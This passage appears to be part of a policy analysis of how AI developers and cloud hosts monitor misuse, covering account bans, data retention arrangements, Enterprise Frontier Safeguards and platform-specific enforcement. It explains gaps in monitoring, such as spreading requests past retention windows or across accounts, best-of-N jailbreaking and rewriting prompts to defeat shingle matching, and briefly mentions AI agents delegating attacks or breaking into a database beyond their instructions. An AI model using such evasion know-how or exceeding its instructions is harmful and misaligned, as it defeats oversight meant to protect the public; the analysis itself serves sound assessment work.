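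Eight months later, according to the Canadian authorities, the account's owner killed her mother and half-brother, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return had missed her second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria so that it can refer users who never mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. As Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, survivors and victims' families allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that the executive named by the plaintiffs took part in the decision,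 or that public relations influenced it.

Whatever the courts decide, the automated monitoring worked. A program flagged the account, and people reviewed and closed it. But closing an account can't prevent a shooting. Only calling the police might have done that, and the decision depended on a judgement about when a call is warranted. Lowering that threshold would also send police to more innocent users, because most people who write about violence never commit it. An assessor looking at a rule against planning violence should therefore study the referral criteria as closely as the classifier.

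### What the number of closed accounts shows

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million that the January 2026 edition of *System Trust and Reporting* reports for the previous six months. The August 2025 edition reports 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million for the second half of 2024.

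The jump could mean that misuse grew, that detection improved or that Anthropic became stricter. It could also reflect more fake sign-ups, since a single reseller may open thousands of accounts and each one adds to the total when Anthropic closes it. The 2025 editions list only breaches of the usage policy as grounds for a ban, while the 2026 editions also include breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions. A user banned only for being in an unsupported country can therefore count the same as one banned for requesting malware.

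Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are mistaken. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is about one reversal for every nine appeals, compared with one for every 24 in late 2024. The number of mistaken bans is probably higher than 42,000, because some wrongly banned users will have given up or opened another account.

OpenAI's transparency page has figures for child-safety reports and government requests for data, but no total for closed accounts. Its EU filings count enforcement actions, but adding these up would overstate the number of users who lost access. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, one piece of content can lead to several actions, and the company records warnings as suspensions. Publishing any figures is still an improvement on 2023, when *The Foundation Model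 Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) found that none of ten major developers published any form of usage reporting.

These totals exclude undetected misuse. If the service in the invented example closed an account for each of the 430 violations it confirmed, it would report 430 closures whether it had missed 70 violations or 70,000. Reading a random sample of unflagged requests would hardly help. With 70 missed violations among 50 million requests, reviewers who read 10,000 requests would have about a 1.4% chance of finding at least one. Planting test violations gives a better estimate, but only for the kinds of misuse the testers think of.

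### What an assessor should ask for

Most large developers can truthfully claim to have monitoring technology. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling the use of AI models, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. The ratings measure only whether the technology exists, not whether it works well enough to enforce a rule. Ansari also found that the technology is ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or moderate capabilities. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence that the developer's monitoring is operating.

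| Ask for | Sign of a pipeline that exists only on paper |
|---|---|
| The classifier or other check that covers each rule, for each model and product | The same phrase about "automated monitoring" for every rule |
| Error rates on live traffic at the current threshold | Accuracy figures from a test set only |
| Flags per day, number of reviewers and usual time from flag to decision | More flags than the reviewers could possibly read |
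| Written criteria for closing accounts and contacting the police, and the name of whoever decides | Criteria that nobody has written down or revised |
| Appeals received and decisions reversed | No reversals, or no record of them |
| The full record of a past case, with dates | Only a count of blocked requests |

Safeguards differ between models from the same company, so coverage has to be checked for each model. Anthropic puts stricter biology classifiers on its more capable models than on its weaker ones, so a statement that Claude has a biology classifier is incomplete unless it names the model.

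Test-set figures can greatly overstate how often a classifier's flags are correct on live traffic. If half the requests in a test set were violations, 99.9% of the flags from the first classifier in the invented example would be correct. In live use, where violations are much rarer, less than 1% of its flags are correct, even though its error rates are the same. A developer that can give only the test-set figure has probably not measured how its classifier performs in use.

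The most direct check is a live test. With the developer's agreement, the assessor uses an ordinary account to send a harmless request designed to trigger a flag, without warning the reviewers. A few days later, the assessor asks when the flag appeared, who read it and what that person decided. If the developer can show only an automatic refusal, the assessor should not count on human review to enforce the rule.

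## What is lost when requests are not kept

Human reviewers and pattern-finding software both need stored requests, and many business customers don't want a developer to store theirs. Hospitals, banks and law firms handle records that they have promised, or are legally required, to keep confidential. Developers offer these customers several storage arrangements, and the checks that still work depend on the arrangement.

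### Four ways to store requests

Under strict zero data retention, a classifier can still block a request during processing. It can often check earlier messages too, because many applications resend the whole conversation with each new message. But the host can't link separate conversations, whether they come from one account or several. If investigators become suspicious a week later, they have no text to read.

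When a host stores only the traffic its classifier flags, reviewers have no text to read from a scheme made up of requests that each looked harmless. The host also can't run an improved classifier on past traffic to find what the old one missed, because it didn't keep those requests.

If the host stores everything for a fixed time, typically 30 days, every check works until the host deletes the text. But if someone takes one harmless-looking step every six weeks, the host never has two of those steps on file at once.

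When the customer stores everything, the logs stay in its own cloud account, and software from the developer or cloud company reads them there. The software can link requests over time, but the customer's employees are the only people who can read those requests.

| What is stored | Blocking in real time | Linking separate requests | Later re-examination | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Lost | Lost | Lost, unless the customer supplies the text |
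| Flagged traffic only | Works | Flagged requests only | Flagged requests only | Flagged requests only |
| Everything, for 30 days | Works | Works within 30 days | Works within 30 days | Works within 30 days |
| Everything, by the customer | Works | Works, by software | By software, while the logs exist | By the customer's staff |

Under an arrangement it calls Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted content on its own infrastructure but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. A developer's statement that it retains requests therefore doesn't mean that its reviewers can read them.

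### Forty requests from one account

Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* relays an example from OpenAI in which someone asks a model about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may point to a planned attack.

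Weak signs can add up over many requests. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 account in 100,000 belongs to a violator, and that an account sends 40 requests, each 1.3 times as likely to come from a violator as from an innocent user. Before anyone looks at the requests, the odds that the account belongs to a violator are 1 to 99,999. If the requests are independent, so that each adds fresh evidence, each one multiplies those odds by 1.3.

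After one request, the odds are 1.3 to 99,999, or about 1 chance in 77,000. No sensible reviewer would spend time on that account. After all 40:

1.3⁴⁰ ≈ 36,119

odds = 36,119 / 99,999 ≈ 0.361

probability = 0.361 / 1.361 ≈ 26.5%

| Requests linked | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the account is a violator's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1 in 77,000 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 1 in 7,300 |
| 20 | 190 | 1 in 530 |
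| 40 | 36,119 | about 1 in 4 |

A host that loses half of the history therefore loses far more than half of the evidence. If the user spreads the 40 requests evenly over 60 days and the host deletes each one after 30, the host never holds more than about 20 at a time. From those, it can calculate a chance of only about 1 in 530. A violator who divides the requests between two accounts gets the same protection unless the host links the accounts.

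Assuming that the requests are independent overstates the evidence against an account. A student writing a thesis on network security may send 40 suspicious-looking requests for a single innocent reason. If the 40 carry only as much information as 10 independent ones, the chance of misuse falls to 1 in 7,300. Even at 26.5%, nearly three in four such accounts are innocent, so the figure justifies having a person read the requests but not closing the account. Zero data retention makes that review impossible because the requests are not kept.

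A host could discard the text and keep only a running score for each account if every request had a fixed weight, as in this example. In practice, a request's weight often depends on the other requests. A question about remote access means little unless it follows a question about a weakness in a particular company's software. Without the text, a reviewer also couldn't check whether the score was fair, and the host couldn't recalculate it with a better classifier.

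### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep on their own APIs

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for most features of its API for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

A customer can ask OpenAI to leave its content out of these abuse logs. If OpenAI approves, the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. One option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps the content out of the logs, but some features may still store conversations so that the customer's app can return to them. The other, zero data retention, also turns off that storage for the main text features.

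Even then, some data remains:

- If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.
- Encrypted data that speeds up repeated prompts can stay on the machines for up to 24 hours.
- Features that depend on storage, such as file uploads and fine-tuning, keep data whatever the customer's general setting.

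OpenAI can also end a customer's eligibility for zero data retention on a particular model, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store and review that customer's flagged requests, an arrangement it calls Safety Retention.

Anthropic's API also has a 30-day retention period for organisations without a zero data retention agreement. Such an agreement does not cover beta products or Claude for Work, which a company's staff may use for ordinary chats, unless the parties agree otherwise. Files uploaded through the Files API are stored until the customer deletes them. When a customer asks for answers in a fixed format, Anthropic may cache some data for up to 24 hours.

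According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, the company sets retention separately for each workspace, a division of a customer's account. A customer may therefore have zero data retention for its main application while Anthropic stores the chats of the customer's employees. An assessor should ask which workspace, feature and model the customer will use, since "we have zero data retention" may be true of only one workspace, feature or model.

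### The case for keeping nothing

Many regulated firms must control who sees a document as well as which company holds it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) lists privileged legal material and drug-safety reports among the records covered by such rules. Adding a supplier that stores data can also require a firm to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts.

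Stored requests can also be stolen. A service that receives 50 million requests a day and keeps them for 30 days holds 1.5 billion at any time. Someone who broke in could take a month of requests from every customer. If the service stored nothing, they could take only the requests that passed through during the break-in.

A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

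Finally, customers who get zero data retention may be less likely to break the rules. Suppose only 1 in 10 million vetted corporate accounts belongs to a violator. The same 40 requests would raise the probability that an account belongs to a violator to only 0.36%, and almost everyone whose requests a reviewer read would be innocent.

However, someone other than the bank could be using a vetted bank's account. Anthropic reports that some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. A bank might want someone to notice if a thief used its account to plan attacks.

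Developers can reduce the privacy risk of keeping logs by restricting who reads them. For models that require data retention, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a small group of approved reviewers who can open conversations only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. These controls reasonably address concerns about curious employees, but they don't address court orders, because Anthropic keeps data beyond 30 days when the law requires it.

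### Compulsory retention for the most capable models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention by default for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. It now requires their data to be stored for at least 30 days. The first Covered Models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* now also lists versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Only approved partners can use Mythos. The storage rule applies on every platform that offers these models and, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, it overrode earlier zero-retention agreements.

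Anthropic argued that more capable models can do more damage when misused and that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A classifier that scores each attempt separately may block 499 and miss the 500th. A developer that stores requests can recognise the series and suspend the account before the attacker succeeds.

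Spying and extortion campaigns can also look harmless when each part is seen separately. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation Anthropic had documented, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic is also looking for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into a database to finish an assigned task, in which case the customer may have done nothing wrong.

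These arguments are strong for cyberattacks, where one step often makes sense only in light of another. They are weaker for the insurance rule, because the requests don't show whether a human review took place, however long Anthropic keeps them.

Anthropic predicted in a risk report, quoted by Channel Insider, that its retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Some customers supported the rule publicly, and Anthropic published endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. But many businesses, especially in regulated industries, told Anthropic they found it difficult to use models that required retention.

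Some customers could turn on retention in one workspace for the new models and leave it off elsewhere. AWS recommended a similar separation to Bedrock customers, according to InfoQ (2026). Separation doesn't help a hospital that wants to use the strongest model on patient records, because those are the records it doesn't want stored.

OpenAI sided with the customers, promising in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) to keep offering zero data retention. But it agreed with Anthropic about the technical problem, acknowledging that its existing checks for these customers examined each interaction individually and that some serious risks might appear only across several. To address this, it proposed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content.

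Anthropic announced its own compromise on September 1, offering some customers a temporary exemption from the retention requirement and a different place to keep the logs. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pressure from business customers. The title overstates the change, because 30-day retention is still the default for every Covered Model.

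### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a customer keep the logs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so an assessor needs to know which ones a customer has chosen. Anthropic charges nothing for the programme, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and data transfers.

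While Anthropic prepared the programme, it let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention. AWS announced the terms for Fable 5 and 5.1 on its services, saying the exemption covers internal use through December 31, 2026. Anthropic has since extended the exemption to Fable 5.2 and says only that it is available "for a limited time". Anthropic can change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse. Real-time classifiers and the usage policy still apply.

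The exemption leaves a gap by Anthropic's own reasoning. The company had argued that it could not detect some serious attacks without stored traffic, then let selected customers use the same models for several months without having their traffic stored. Limiting the exemption to internal applications reduces the risk, because fewer strangers can reach the model through the customer's account, but an attacker could still get in with stolen credentials.

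Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the safeguards entered public beta in late November. Customers still have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying does not guarantee access. A customer that has not joined the programme when its exemption ends on December 31 will have to accept ordinary retention or use an older model, unless Anthropic extends the exemption.

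According to Pogorelec, when the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its own storage or through an API. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own logs. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read those conversations. On some cloud platforms, the cloud company rather than Anthropic runs the monitoring.

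The customer therefore has to provide people to review the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large bank probably already has a team that investigates suspicious activity by employees, and that team may understand the bank's work better than Anthropic's reviewers would. A small company may have nobody available to read an alert overnight.

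OpenAI's version gives the customer a larger role in enforcement. Under Private Safety Processing, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer may then share the underlying content to explain itself or appeal. OpenAI planned to start rolling the system out in September, and its API terms now list it as an option for customers with zero data retention.

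OpenAI can therefore act without the customer's agreement, but on very little evidence. If three in four flagged accounts are innocent, as in the 40-request example, its staff can't tell from a label such as "cyber, high severity" which account to close. The customer can supply the missing context by sharing conversations, but a dishonest customer can choose which ones to share.

Anthropic's programme works best when the customer wants to stop the misuse. If a bank employee uses Claude to write malware, the bank has good reason to investigate. But if managers at a surveillance contractor order staff to use Claude to track people without their consent, an alert sent to the contractor would reach the people responsible for the breach. The breach might not trigger an alert at all, because the signals Anthropic lists for the programme concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials.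 An assessor should ask whether the monitoring covers the rule in question, and whether anyone outside the customer's organisation will learn of a breach.

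## Models sold through cloud platforms

A bank that buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft deals with two companies. The developer wrote the usage policy, but the cloud company sends the bill and often runs the model. The cloud company may also know the bank better than the developer, because it already has the bank's contracts, payment history and other software. Each of the three cloud companies divides enforcement with the developer differently, and one has changed its arrangement twice in 2026.

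### Who sells the model and who runs it

AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Claude on Bedrock, although AWS runs the model. AWS also runs Alibaba's Qwen models there, but sells those itself. Customers who use Claude on Bedrock agree to Anthropic's terms, which require them to follow the usage policy and answer reasonable questions about their use. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the policy. Ending the contract over a breach takes longer, because Anthropic must give 30 days' notice, during which the customer can fix the breach.

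It is unclear what Anthropic would base its reasonable belief on, because Bedrock's design prevents it from seeing prompts and responses. In April 2026, an AWS page still reserved the right to share anonymised classifier results with model developers such as Anthropic. From those results, Anthropic might have learned that some Claude traffic looked like malware, though not who sent it. The current version of the page no longer mentions such sharing. Anthropic's remaining sources are complaints, press reports, whatever AWS chooses to pass on, and the customer's own answers.

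AWS handles the traffic and can also cut it off. When its software finds a possible violation, AWS may email the address on the customer's account to ask for an explanation. If the customer breaks the terms or doesn't reply, AWS may suspend the customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock.

Some of Anthropic's safeguards work on Bedrock even though Anthropic can't see the traffic. When AWS launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health. The switch can happen partway through a conversation. An attacker therefore loses access to the stronger model within seconds, but Anthropic doesn't learn who the attacker is.

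Anthropic also has to trust AWS to run those safeguards as agreed. In his study of monitoring methods, Ansari treats the company that runs a model as a possible adversary that might lie about which model it is running. A large cloud company has little reason to do that. The more realistic risk is that it pays less attention than the developer would to a rule it didn't write.

An entire model can also become unavailable on a cloud platform. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that US export controls halted access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, and that Fable 5 was available on Bedrock again on July 1. Withdrawing a model requires no evidence about any customer, and it also cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong.

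### Amazon's operator-access model

AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes the software that now runs models on Bedrock. AWS designed Mantle so that its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data, whereas most companies protect such data partly by forbidding staff to look at it. Classifiers can still score a prompt while the system processes it.

In April 2026 AWS combined this design with fully automated abuse detection, so no employee read prompts or answers. This protected privacy but made doubtful cases hard to settle. If a classifier flagged code that either a criminal or a hired security tester might have requested, AWS could not read the conversation for context and could only ask the customer.

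AWS now says that zero operator access has exceptions. AWS may store and review apparent child sexual abuse material, and for particular models it stores traffic after the model has answered. AWS employees may read conversations with Fable 5, so an assessor who sees "zero operator access" in a customer's security documents should ask which model the customer uses.

### Claude Fable 5 on four routes

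Customers can buy Fable 5 through cloud companies in at least four ways. AWS bills customers for two of these, including Claude Platform on AWS, a service that AWS says Anthropic operates.

| Route | Who runs the model | Traffic kept | Who may read it | Does Anthropic receive it? | Who can suspend the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | All, for up to 30 days | AWS reviewers | No | AWS, or Anthropic under its contract |
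| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | All, for 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Yes | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Google | All, for up to 30 days | Google reviewers, if flagged | Yes, the customer must enable sharing | Google, or Anthropic under its contract |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | All, for 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Yes | Anthropic |

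These are the standard terms, without the temporary exemption for customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

**Amazon** began with the opposite rule. At the June launch, it required customers to choose a setting called `provider_data_share`, which let AWS send their traffic to Anthropic, and warned them that the data would leave AWS's security boundary. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that traffic to every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed with AWS.

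AWS has since replaced `provider_data_share` with `aws_review`. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the traffic and may review it, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, but Anthropic receives none of it. The old setting still works for customers who chose it in June, but it no longer shares any data. An assessor who finds it in an account could easily conclude, wrongly, that Anthropic is monitoring the account's traffic.

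According to its abuse-detection page, AWS may have humans review only traffic that a classifier has flagged, but its retention page allows review "on any request". The difference matters for schemes made up of harmless-looking steps, because classifiers might not flag any of them. AWS does run automated analysis on all stored traffic, so it has some chance of finding such a scheme.

According to Google Cloud, customers must still enable sharing of prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring before they can use Fable 5. This is a large change from the 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud, which gave Anthropic usage figures but not the text of prompts or answers.

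In its guidance on the retention rule, Anthropic tells customers that data retained on Google's platform stays in Google's cloud, which doesn't quite match Google's description. The guidance may be out of date, as AWS's June announcement now is. But both descriptions could be true if Anthropic's software examines the logs where Google stores them, since Google says that both it and the model's developer run automated tools on logged data. Only a written answer from Google or Anthropic would establish whether Anthropic's investigators can open a Google customer's conversations.

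**Microsoft** leaves Anthropic to run Claude and names it as the data processor, the company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. One Claude model, Fable, is offered only on Anthropic's computers. When other Claude models run on Microsoft's computers, Anthropic can still review flagged content there, and it keeps classifier scores, account identifiers and billing data on its own systems. Enforcement is therefore much the same whether a customer buys Claude through Microsoft or directly from Anthropic.

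Many customers dislike this. A consultant quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) said that a big Dutch bank did not allow use of Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how the service handles data. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of Fable while its lawyers reviewed the retention rule, under which Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

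Customers who want to keep their prompts from Anthropic can use its models through Amazon Bedrock. Most will do so for ordinary reasons of confidentiality. A customer planning to break Anthropic's rules could do the same, but would then have to evade AWS's safeguards.

The published terms have not kept up with model releases. AWS's pages mention Fable 5 and 5.1 but not Fable 5.2. Google applies its stricter logging to all versions of Fable, but its sentence about sharing data with Anthropic mentions only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's 30-day rule covers Fable 5.2 on every platform, but it is necessary to check for each customer who may read that traffic on Bedrock or Google's platform.

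### What a second reader adds

When a cloud company shares traffic with the model's developer, both can check it for violations. Suppose 1,000 requests break Anthropic's rule against tracking people without consent, and the cloud company's monitoring would recognise 600 of them. Anthropic's monitoring would recognise more, say 800, because Anthropic wrote the rule and sees how people abuse Claude elsewhere.

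If only the cloud company looks, 400 violations go unnoticed. If both look and their mistakes are unrelated, the share that both miss is:

0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

In this example, if the two companies' mistakes are unrelated, sharing catches 320 more violations and only 80 go unnoticed. The mistakes are probably related, however, because both companies find the same ambiguous requests hard. In the worst case, Anthropic recognises everything the cloud company does plus another 200 violations, so sharing catches 200 more and 200 still go unnoticed.

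The gain is very small when the evidence of a breach lies outside the text, as with the rule on insurance claims. If each company recognises 5% of breaches, together they recognise less than 10%.

Sharing also lets Anthropic connect accounts on different platforms, which would help against resellers like those in the distillation campaigns. But AWS and Google know who pays for an account and what else the customer runs, so they can detect some violations better than Anthropic can.

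### Google's rules for its own models and for other companies' models

Google applies three different monitoring regimes on one platform, depending on the model.

Google uses classifiers to check traffic automatically for most of its own models. If they detect suspicious activity that needs investigating, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read the flagged ones. The logs contain prompts but not answers, so a reviewer could see that someone asked for malware but not whether the model supplied it.

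Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a contract that replaces the standard online terms for Google's cloud services, are exempt from this logging by default. The classifiers still run, but Google stores no prompts for an employee to examine. If a classifier flags one of these customers, Google may have little more than the flag.

The second regime covers Google Frontier Models. So far, the only one listed is Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version of Google's model for security work. Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but it stores the logs inside the customer's environment. Its software examines usage patterns and breaks the text into anonymised "shingles" (short, overlapping runs of text).

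Shingles, which are overlapping sequences of words, make it possible to spot near-copies without a person reading either one. A 20-word prompt contains 18 three-word shingles, and changing one word in the middle alters only three of them, so the new prompt shares the other 15 with the old one. An attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt would therefore be easy to detect, though one who rewrites each request from scratch would be hard to detect this way.

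Google has no right under its frontier-model terms to have people review these logs. A separate clause still allows human review of flagged prompts from customers on the standard online terms, but not from customers with a master agreement. Google describes the arrangement for master-agreement customers as consistent with zero data retention. This stretches the term, because their prompts are stored for up to 30 days, although no Google employee may read them.

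The third regime is much stricter and covers other companies' most capable models, which Google calls "Advanced AI". These include all versions of Fable and Mythos, as well as OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google logs every prompt and answer, and its employees may assess any that are flagged.

The list also includes some weaker Claude models when a customer uses them under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. It seems sensible for Google to get more records when the customer gets fewer refusals.

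### The Advanced AI Safety Addendum

Before a customer can use any of these models, someone with authority to bind the customer must accept an extra contract for each project. This contract, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed on May 27, 2026, instructs Google to store prompts and answers outside the customer's account and permits automated and human review. It applies "regardless of any previous elections or permissions" by the customer, and it prevails over the rest of the agreement if they conflict. A customer therefore can't rely on an earlier promise from Google not to log the customer's prompts.

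Google may use the stored data only to ensure safe and compliant use, which includes looking for breaches of its own policies and of "any other contract terms such as use restrictions". That wording is broad enough to include a developer's usage policy, and Google says elsewhere that it uses this monitoring to enforce Anthropic's terms. But the wording doesn't oblige Google to look for every breach. For example, it lets Google check whether a customer has broken Anthropic's rule on insurance claims, but Google may have no classifier for that rule.

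The addendum allows storage for up to 60 days, while Google's documentation gives 30. Google may have reserved more time than it uses. A hospital deciding whether to send patient records would be safer planning for the contract's 60 days, but an investigator should count on the data being available for only 30.

A project can be exempt from the addendum if the model's developer offers zero data retention and approves the customer. Google does the logging, but the developer decides which customers are exempt from it. Anthropic likewise decides which customers qualify for an exemption when using Claude on AWS.

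### Whether large customers are watched least

For ordinary models, large customers can usually avoid human review more easily than small ones. Google exempts customers with master agreements by default. Microsoft lets Azure customers apply to reduce abuse monitoring only if a Microsoft account team manages them or they belong to an eligible programme. Account teams and negotiated contracts usually go to customers that spend a lot, so a two-person start-up on standard terms can't get either just by asking.

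Microsoft sells some models itself, including OpenAI's, and the developers of these models never receive the customers' prompts. According to Microsoft, software looks for signs of repeated abuse and may then select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers. Another AI model usually reviews the sample, and authorised Microsoft employees read it if necessary. For a customer with reduced monitoring, Microsoft stores nothing for human review, although the automated checks can continue. If those checks find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again.

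Microsoft doesn't state how long it keeps the samples. Simon (2025) noted in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, that Microsoft had removed a sentence from its privacy page that promised storage for up to 30 days. AWS says it keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days, though eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. Google logs all traffic to the GPT models on its Advanced AI list. If someone spread an attack over several innocent-looking requests to one of those models, Google would have the full sequence, but AWS or Microsoft might have none of it.

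Large customers are probably less likely to break the rules, because the cloud company knows who they are, they have compliance departments, and they have a lot to lose from a breach of contract. But a large customer can also do more damage. If one large customer in 10,000 breaks a rule, compared with one small customer in 1,000, and the large customer's violation affects 100 times as many people, then the expected harm per customer is ten times higher for large customers.

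The cloud company also has more to lose than the model's developer when it suspends a large customer. A customer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on storage and computing can take that business elsewhere over a dispute about one AI model. The developer loses only its share of the revenue from the model, and the public is likely to blame the developer if the model causes harm. This difference in incentives is a reason to let the developer see at least some of the evidence of misuse.

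Google's Advanced AI rules, by contrast, contain no general exemption for customers with master agreements, so a bank with such an agreement still has its prompts to Fable, Anthropic's strongest model, logged. The same bank could use most of Google's own Gemini models on the same platform without having any prompts logged for abuse monitoring. The difference exists because Anthropic insisted on retention.

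### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

A cloud company that can't read its customers' content still has billing and traffic records. Microsoft's 2025 investigation of the Israeli military shows how much these records can reveal. The investigation concerned cloud storage as well as AI, and the rule at issue was Microsoft's own ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but a host enforcing a developer's usage policy would have the same kinds of records.

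On August 6, 2025, The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reporters relied on sources in Israeli intelligence and leaked Microsoft documents. Nine days later, Microsoft responded by announcing a review led by outside lawyers.

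Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military and announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that its cloud and AI products had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Microsoft was investigating a different question in that review, so the result doesn't contradict the later one. Still, Microsoft had apparently not learned of the phone recordings through its ordinary monitoring.

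Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, reported the new review's first findings on September 25. The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, because its privacy commitments prevented them from opening the customer's content. The records supported parts of The Guardian's account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

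Storage figures can show that a customer keeps an enormous amount of data in a particular country, but not whether the data consists of phone calls, whose calls they are, or whether a court approved the recording. A national film archive might use as much space. Once the journalists had said what to look for, Microsoft could check whether the amounts, places and dates in its figures matched their account. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

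In the earlier formula, Microsoft's P(seen) was close to 1 for billing records and 0 for content. P(recognised) was very low until August, then rose sharply when someone outside the company supplied the missing context. A host that relies on billing records will therefore probably confirm allegations more often than it discovers violations.

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions held by Israel's defence ministry, along with the storage and AI services attached to them. It kept its relationship with the Israeli military and said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Few technology companies have tried to restrict a government customer's use of their services, but Microsoft's action was narrow.

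Microsoft also acted late. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft ended the use of its services but not the surveillance. A model available only through one company would be harder to replace than cloud storage, though several developers now sell similar models.

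Microsoft later gave its employees a new way to report concerns about how customers use its technology, which could help it learn of future cases from its own staff rather than from the press. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft's processing of the data. A regulator can demand records that journalists can get only through leaks.

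### Clauses and settings to check

An assessor should first ask which exact product is in use, since "Claude on AWS" could mean a service run by Amazon or one run by Anthropic. The assessor can then tell from the following settings what happens to the traffic.

| Platform | What to check | How to read the answer |
|---|---|---|
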